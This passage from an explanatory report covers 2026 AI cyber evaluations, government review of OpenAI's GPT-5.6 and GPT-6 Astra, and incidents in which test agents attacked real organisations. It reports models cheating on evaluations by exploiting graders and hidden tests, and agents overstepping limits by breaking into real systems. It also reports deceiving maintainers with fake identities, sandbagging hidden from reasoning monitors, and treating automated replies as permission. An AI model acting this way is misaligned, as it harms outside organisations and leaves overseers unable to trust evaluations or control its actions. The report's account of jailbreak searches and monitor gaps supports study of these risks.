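| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 15.1% | 24.9% |
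| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in current products | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |
| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out a long attack | About 25% | 28% |

Sol's gains were largest on OpenAI's own runs of SEC-Bench Pro and ExploitBench. Its 73.5% on ExploitBench includes credit for partial progress, so it is not the share of flaws for which Sol finished an exploit. ExploitGym counts only finished exploits. Sol scored 24.9% on it, about two-thirds higher than GPT-5.5's 15.1%, though OpenAI says Sol "almost doubles" GPT-5.5's result. With six hours instead of two, Sol reached 33.7%.

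On ExploitBench, Sol came close to Mythos Preview's 74.2% with about a third as many output tokens, but was further behind Mythos 5's 78%. Each token also cost about a quarter as much as Mythos Preview's at list prices, so the output for a similar result would cost roughly a twelfth as much. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets would care about that saving as well as the score.

OpenAI tested whether Sol was Critical using VulnLMP, an internal test in which the model searches widely used and well-protected software, including browsers, for days at a time. Sol found credible memory flaws and turned some of them into building blocks for an exploit. It got further than a crash with one flaw, which GPT-5.5 had not done, but it never built a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle was Sol's poor judgment about which leads deserved more work and which bugs could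 only cause a crash.

Irregular found Sol about as capable as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. On FrontierCyber, Sol found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws. The overall difference between the two models on this test was small. If each challenge is an independent trial, two equally capable models would show a difference at least that large more than 10% of the time.

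CyScenarioBench shows a larger change over a longer period. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the benchmark's challenges, whereas Sol solved seven of 11 at least once. Most of that gain came with GPT-5.5, which was on sale before anyone asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Irregular still found Sol weak against hardened targets and at keeping an operation hidden.

### How OpenAI tried to contain it

OpenAI trained the models to refuse harmful requests and kept the two-stage monitor it had used with earlier models. For Sol and Terra it added activation classifiers, which watch patterns inside the model as it writes. If these suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check clears it. The monitor also blocks some defensive work, such as large-scale vulnerability searches by agents, unless the user belongs to the trusted access scheme.

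On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 81.6% of high-risk cyber material, compared with 94.8% for biology. A cyber monitor can miss some requests and still stop a serious attack, because such an attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each dangerous exchange had an independent 18.4% chance of getting through, five in a row would get through about once in 4,700 attempts. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, since a prompt that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time.

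OpenAI therefore used over 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI's repairs. This is good evidence that OpenAI closed that gap, though the company expects people to find others.

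### The reason officials gave

Officials did not publicly cite any test result as the reason for the request. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Quartz reports that both OpenAI and the administration saw the model as equal to Mythos 5. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) describes a more general worry that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit the software flaws such models find.

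The ExploitBench scores give some support to the comparison with Mythos, but OpenAI published them only when the preview began, and neither OpenAI nor the government has said which results officials had seen before then. The public therefore knows roughly what worried officials, but not what findings would have led them not to ask for a limited preview.

### One model, three estimates

A government that set a limit by test score would also have to decide how to count the score. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested Sol's general programming ability. It published its results on the day the preview began. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time.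 UK AISI's time horizon uses 80% instead.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

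To see why this makes the estimate so uncertain, suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four.

| How the tester treats cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
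| As a success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the example, the model's 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule, equal to their length under the second and longer under the third, even though the model's behaviour is the same. For Sol, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, as UK AISI calculated from METR's data, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

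How a test should score cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that wants a dependable programmer should count cheating as failure. A government worried about hacking has less reason to, because breaking into a test to read its hidden files is itself hacking on a small scale. But it shouldn't count every such attempt as a success either, since a real target may not have the weaknesses of a badly protected test. ExploitGym involves a similar choice. It gives no credit when a model breaks in through a different bug from the intended one, which makes scores comparable but leaves out break-ins that would be just as useful to an attacker.

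METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, relying partly on scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI suggests that Sol's cheating may come from training meant to make it more persistent. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Sol did things the user had not asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

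### Whether OpenAI could have refused

Formally, OpenAI could have declined the request. It described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. After the limits ended, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the June executive order, which rules out mandatory preclearance, and said any tests or meetings were also voluntary.

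The official was disputing Axios' report that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but according to Smillie, OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from the government's leadership before the public release. When CNBC's interviewer asked Altman what had happened in the "government approval process", he did not object to the description and called the process "very productive". OpenAI thus acted as though it had asked for and received permission that it supposedly did not need.

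OpenAI had good reason to comply with the government's request. Lutnick had sent Anthropic the export-control letter only 12 days before he spoke to Altman. The industry had seen him use export controls, so he did not need to mention them. A source told Axios that in this conversation Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said he had warned Altman not to release it publicly without the agencies' approval.

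Anthropic's experience also suggested that talking to officials was not enough. A person close to Anthropic told Dawn that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, but officials complained that Anthropic had gone ahead without explicit approval. Depending on who was right, either the government could withdraw its approval within days, or a company could get into trouble for lacking an approval that the law did not require. Either way, it made sense for OpenAI to get a clear answer before a public launch.

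Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now criticises the administration, drew the same lesson in a post quoted by Techyes, writing that frontier developers should understand that "you do need an explicit green light from the government now". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, called the government's use of existing powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Ball's and Iwry's descriptions fit OpenAI's position in late June better than the White House official's, although no law or published order required the company to wait.

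OpenAI also had its own reasons to agree. Altman told staff that the preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* notes that government involvement gave the company some political cover, since critics would find it harder to blame OpenAI alone if something went wrong. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request and may even have gained from accepting it. But refusing could have meant losing the whole launch, and a company in that position has much less freedom than the official's statement implies.

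### Whether the delay was worth it

On at least one test of exploit building, Sol came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general sale. Holding Sol back for two weeks gave a second team time to look for problems before millions of people could use it, and Altman said the team found some. If OpenAI had released a faulty model and withdrawn it later, attackers would have kept any exploits they had already built with it. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not capture every way someone might use Sol, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for releasing it in phases.

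The preview probably gave defenders little head start. Glasswing began with more than 50 organisations and had months to work, yet most of the open-source flaws it reported remained unpatched. The roughly 20 companies in the preview could not do much better in 13 days. The case for the delay therefore depends on how much it improved the safeguards.

OpenAI argued in its June announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The point about defenders is the strongest. OpenAI's tests suggested that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, so a wide release could help defenders more than attackers. The company expects this advantage to shrink as models improve, so a delay leaves defenders less time to benefit from it. Attackers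 can also use open-weight models, which governments cannot hold back in the same way.

Irregular's results also weaken the case for limiting Sol's release. If GPT-5.5 could already find the most severe flaws that Sol found, keeping Sol from the public removed less risk than the comparison with Mythos suggests. The strongest counterargument is that Sol scored better at building exploits, since finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

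OpenAI has a commercial interest in fast releases, and the restriction put it at a disadvantage for part of the time. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, eight days before GPT-5.6 became available, although Fable 5's safeguards still passed cyber requests to a weaker model. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan are concerned that officials can favour one developer over another when there are no published criteria and no way to appeal. Altman could speak directly to the commerce and treasury secretaries and the national cyber director. A small company with an equally capable model but without that access might wait much longer than two weeks.

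Altman told CNBC that government testing is good as long as the process is "understandable, fair, quick", and he expected the next round to go more smoothly. The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick, but it was hard to understand from outside because the government did not explain how it chose among customers and OpenAI did not say what it changed. Nobody outside the talks can therefore judge whether 13 days of limited access made the model safer or only delayed its wider release.

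## Cyber tests that reached real companies

On 11 July 2026, two days after GPT-5.6 went on general release, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant them to attack practice targets. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI had also acknowledged that agents had acted against real people or organisations during cyber tests.

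### Why cyber tests carry a risk of their own

In a cyber test, the tester tells a capable agent to break into a target and lets it work with reduced safeguards, sometimes for more than a day. The target is supposed to be fictional, but if someone sets the test's boundary wrongly, the agent may attack a real company, without the classifiers that would normally stop it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cyber tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. At that scale, even a very small risk per run matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500, broke into real systems. If every run independently carried this risk, a tester would have about a 0.4% chance of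 at least one break-in over 100 runs and an 88% chance over 50,000. The actual risk was less even, since four of the six runs came from the same faulty test.

Tasks that seem impossible worsen the problem, because agents rarely give up on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark they were attempting. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

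### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The blogger Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions over the whole campaign, which began on 9 July. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also puts the number of agents at about 1,200. His organisation, Redwood Research, worked on the investigation with METR.

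The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for internal systems. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and got into an application run by a customer of another cloud company. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had not intended to release.

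Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI staff found the agents after an alert on 19 July and linked them to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the agents entered the live systems.

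OpenAI might have prevented the break-in if it had understood earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how serious the agents' behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

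### Four developers and one testing firm

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and more cases followed. Most occurred in tests by the security lab Irregular.

| Test | When agents acted | Whom they reached | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models, with Irregular | From April | Three organisations | 30 July |
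| An earlier Anthropic model, with Irregular | January | Outside organisations | September |
| OpenAI's models, with Irregular | – | A real website | 4 August |
| Meta's model, with Irregular | – | One unnamed organisation | 5 August |
| Google's model, with Irregular | May | Three companies | September |
| UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | Open-source maintainers and others | 4 August |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found the first three cases by the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In a second case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's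 database. In the third, an internal research model broke into an organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar points out that the earliest of the three cases went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic also missed a fourth case in its first search, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR.

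Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, records of what its models wrote and did, and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring, but transcripts can be misleading. METR found that 7% of those it examined in the OpenAI case were spoofed. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor treated the targets as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning.

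Meta's statement came on the same day as a report in The Information that named the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full account once it had the facts. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, which Google did not confirm until September.

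In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular denies that the incidents in its tests involved a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that some of Irregular's tests had internet access for realism, but that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how to run them. The cases show how far one supplier's mistake can spread when most of the leading companies use it, so they are not independent evidence that four developers were each careless in the same way. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

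Developers disagree more about how much to blame the models than about the misconfiguration. In July Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure, because the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

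In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. Proper isolation would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases, but these results give developers little reason to rely on the model to avoid harmful actions if isolation fails.

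### UK AISI's runs on the live internet

UK AISI connected its agents to the internet to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

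In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended the runs within about an hour. AISI published its account a week later.

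AISI had disabled classifiers that public products have, so the 8% figure does not describe those products. The task was also unusually hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. However, some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

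The 8% rate is also not a reliable guide to other tests. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. The findings are more relevant to the vetted partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it was developing safety practices for those partners.

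### What testers halted and changed

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July. It later quarantined the research model's weights and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations, including those by outside testers, on 23 July. Internal evaluations resumed soon after, and external ones had resumed by 31 August. The company also halted higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some high-risk environments remained on hold.

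A pause in testing prevents accidents, but it also leaves the developer knowing less about its newest models. It is therefore safest when development waits too. Anthropic resumed with stricter rules for outside testers:

- They must run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and check this before each one.
- They should confirm that the agent can solve the task without leaving the exercise.
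- The prompt must say which targets and actions are allowed, and must tell the agent not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor should end the run if the agent exceeds those limits.

UK AISI now requires its staff to justify giving a model internet access, and is adding live monitoring. Both changes make tests safer but somewhat less realistic, since human attackers use the internet freely. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, advises developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

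### Harm before any release decision

The June executive order ties its voluntary review to a model's planned release date, but the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack had no such date. OpenAI had started training it and several related models in May and June, so the harm came within about two months of the start of training.

A model can still be dangerous after a successful launch review. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its public release on 9 July, yet agents running Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident within days of the release, and Sol later acted outside its task in UK AISI's test. In both cases the testers ran Sol with reduced safeguards, so checking the public version's protections could not have prevented the harm.

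Consultation tied to a launch date therefore comes too late to prevent accidents like these. To help, officials would need to know when a developer gives a capable agent dangerous work and who has checked the test's boundary. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised a similar point with Meta, asking how the company authorises weaker safeguards during evaluations. Launch reviews are still useful against misuse by the public, which could affect many more people than these accidents did.

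Moving government tests earlier would not be enough, because such tests can cause accidents, as UK AISI's did, and each additional tester has to set up another boundary correctly. Outside scrutiny that continues between launches would address more of the problem. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to its own risk staff's. They can publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic grants this access voluntarily. Some proposals for compulsory oversight would extend the law to models that companies use only internally.

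## GPT-6 Astra: the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyber risk

OpenAI was still investigating the attack on Hugging Face when tests of its next general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, showed large gains in programming and hacking. On the evening of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the highest level in its policy, and announced this the next day. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

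A Critical model requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI tightened controls on its own staff's use of Astra without waiting for a final rating. It encrypted saved versions of the model, limited access to them, monitored everything Astra did with tools, and kept people on call to stop a run. New versions had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not yet meet these requirements.

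Some training had already stopped because of the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August OpenAI said that the attack and the early evidence about Astra had made stronger safeguards urgent. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, and some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The Critical rating delayed OpenAI by some weeks, but the company released the model to the public after its leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough.

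### The tests behind the rating

Under OpenAI's policy, a model counts as Critical if it can either exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, the tests that had first put a model at High in February, because models had come so close to the maximum that the results were no longer informative. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known Chrome flaws, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Some of that score may reflect memory, since in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used that one instead.

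OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious flaws in the same JavaScript engine, all made public after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra succeeded in running code of its own choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

The table compares the two models on other tests. The last three rows come from Irregular, which had changed the number of challenges since it tested Sol in June.

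| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Taking apart compiled programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software of the kind OpenAI uses to contain its agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in current products (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attacks completed at least once (CyScenarioBench) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
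| Average success rate on those long attacks | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI's own experts ran the two trials that most closely matched the definition, both on widely used software, one on a browser and one on an operating system kernel. Astra had the source code, a few common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts watched for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, as a human researcher normally would.

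After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser that used previously unknown flaws to escape the sandbox and run commands on the machine. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the released version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In the kernel trial Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in no more than 12 hours. Sol did not build a complete exploit on its own in OpenAI's similar test in June.

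These attacks are the kind the first route describes, but one browser and one kernel may not count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI bases the rating on its combined results and does not say which route Astra met. It also withholds the products' names and configurations because some systems may still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot judge how well protected the targets were.

Irregular's results leave room for doubt about the Critical rating. Astra broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, the hardest in the evaluation. Under a stricter reading of the definition, OpenAI could have kept Astra at High in September, though the browser trial makes that hard to recommend.

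Support for the second route came three months later, on 1 December, when UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs. Sol failed every time. With only 11 runs, Astra's results are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%.

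The models got only a goal, and they designed experiments and built their own tools to reach it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. It also lists ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and no security staff were watching. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore good evidence that Astra can move through a hardened network from inside, but weak evidence that it could break in or avoid detection.

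Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it advised businesses to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### What the public got and what defenders got

OpenAI released one model with different limits for different users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version was limited at launch to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked from writing exploits. The model also refuses most dual-use security requests from accounts that OpenAI's systems flag as higher-risk.

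Vetted defenders get more access through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access scheme. A small group of testers had the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to offer them more widely through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Individual members must turn on extra account security, or they get the standard version. OpenAI measured how often Astra completes security tasks under the two sets of limits.

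| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities | Below 100% | 100% |
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system with its owner's permission | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| A broader set of advanced cyber requests | – | 3.5% |

The second row shows the main drawback for defenders. A small software company without Daybreak access can ask Astra to help repair a suspected flaw, but the model will rarely show whether an attacker could exploit it. Daybreak Blue lifts most of this restriction for those who qualify. The figure in the last row is low because OpenAI wants to keep blocking work outside the tier's purpose. These rates come from OpenAI's own set of tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how often the model refuses real security workers.

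Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a flagged task sent through the API stops. OpenAI acknowledged that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

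### How well the safeguards work

OpenAI had to guard against both misuse of Astra and harmful actions that Astra might take unasked. To test the safeguards against misuse, it used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to get past Astra's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, while Sol refused 59%. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so training against one particular attacker does not fully explain the improvement. The test did not include the classifiers that check public users' requests.

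Four private firms attacked the safeguards as a whole. They could see which stage had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The search had advantages outsiders lack, including access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. Still, its success shows that one team's failure to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists.

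To test whether Astra would exceed its instructions, OpenAI added a decoy to the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a second system that the model could break into to get the answer. Sol mounted a serious attack on the decoy in about 55% of runs, but Astra never did. In a separate test of office work, Sol looked for a way around a restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

A week after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to put more emphasis on the limits of such results. The decoy test covers two planted services during unusually hard puzzles, so a score of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo therefore does not consider the low rate of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about how Astra behaves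 elsewhere.

OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions during tool use and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so some harm could occur before it stops the task. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it reveals in its reasoning. When OpenAI told each model to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

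OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. Such underperformance can't have lowered Astra's cyber rating, which is already the highest, but it could make a later model look safer than it is. Monitoring works much better when the harmful act is obvious. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoy, a monitor that also saw its actions caught every successful attack.

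### Supply-chain attacks in UK AISI's simulation

AISI tested Astra's conduct before launch and got a less reassuring result. It built a simulation to see whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, in which someone puts malicious code into software that other people's systems depend on. AISI built it because models had attempted such attacks against real open-source projects in earlier accidents, including one of AISI's own in July.

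The model had to solve a difficult security exercise after a series of failed attempts. It appeared to have accidental internet access, and nobody had asked it to attack anything outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the responses to its commands, so it could not reach a real network, project or person. AISI also switched off the cyber classifiers meant to block such behaviour in the public version.

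Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, it invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. The system card, published almost four weeks earlier, gives a lower AISI figure of 12% (60 of 499 samples). AISI may have used different scenarios or counted differently for the later figure.

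When AISI made the ban on internet use more explicit, the number of attacks fell from 60 to 2 in 500 samples, according to the system card. Astra also often sent requests for permission, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that lets Astra work unattended would therefore need to prevent it from treating automatic messages as consent.

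The main caveat is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it was sure that nobody could get hurt. But models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's stated belief that a system is simulated doesn't reliably show that it would leave a real one alone. AISI considers it possible that Astra would try the same thing outside a simulation.

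Sol behaved far worse than Astra in OpenAI's decoy test but better than Astra in AISI's simulation. These results can both be true, because a model may have learned to leave a test's own infrastructure alone without learning to stay off what looks like the open internet. Whether Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned model to date", as the company describes it, therefore depends heavily on which situations are tested.

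### What the US government did

The August framework for voluntary reviews appears to have applied to Astra, since Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted the model. The White House finished the framework 31 days before the rollout, which left just enough time for a full 30-day review.

There is no public information on what the agencies tested, how long they took, what they found, or whether they asked OpenAI to change the model or limit its release. OpenAI's post explaining the Critical rating does not mention the government, and the system card's cyber chapter describes outside tests by Irregular but none by an American agency. *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, says the US government was among Astra's first testers, but this is weak evidence and adds little to Altman's remark.

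OpenAI presents the limits on Astra as its own decision under its own policy. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, the public learned within days that officials had asked for a restricted preview and were approving customers. In September, outsiders could learn far more about Astra's capabilities than about the government's view of the model.

### Two later models

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. According to Axadle, it did so over safety concerns. OpenAI offered Astra widely and blocked certain requests, while Google at first limited who could use Argon, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Limiting access depends less on classifiers to tell attackers from defenders, but it leaves most defenders without the model. By mid-October the American and British governments had access to Argon.

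On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. OpenAI had released Astra despite its great hacking ability, believing the model would respect its limits, but it had less reason to believe this of GPT-6.1.

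By December AISI had tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI had moved on from GPT-6.1. The new model solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, about 40% of the cost for GPT-6 Astra. That test measures what a model can do when someone tells it to attack, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault that stopped GPT-6.1.

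## Proposals to make government testing compulsory

The two leading American developers called for compulsory testing of frontier models in 2026, as did advocacy groups on the left and the right. Their plans differ on which companies a law should cover, who should run the tests, what should happen to a model that fails, and whether the rules should apply to models that a company uses only internally.

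### The plans compared

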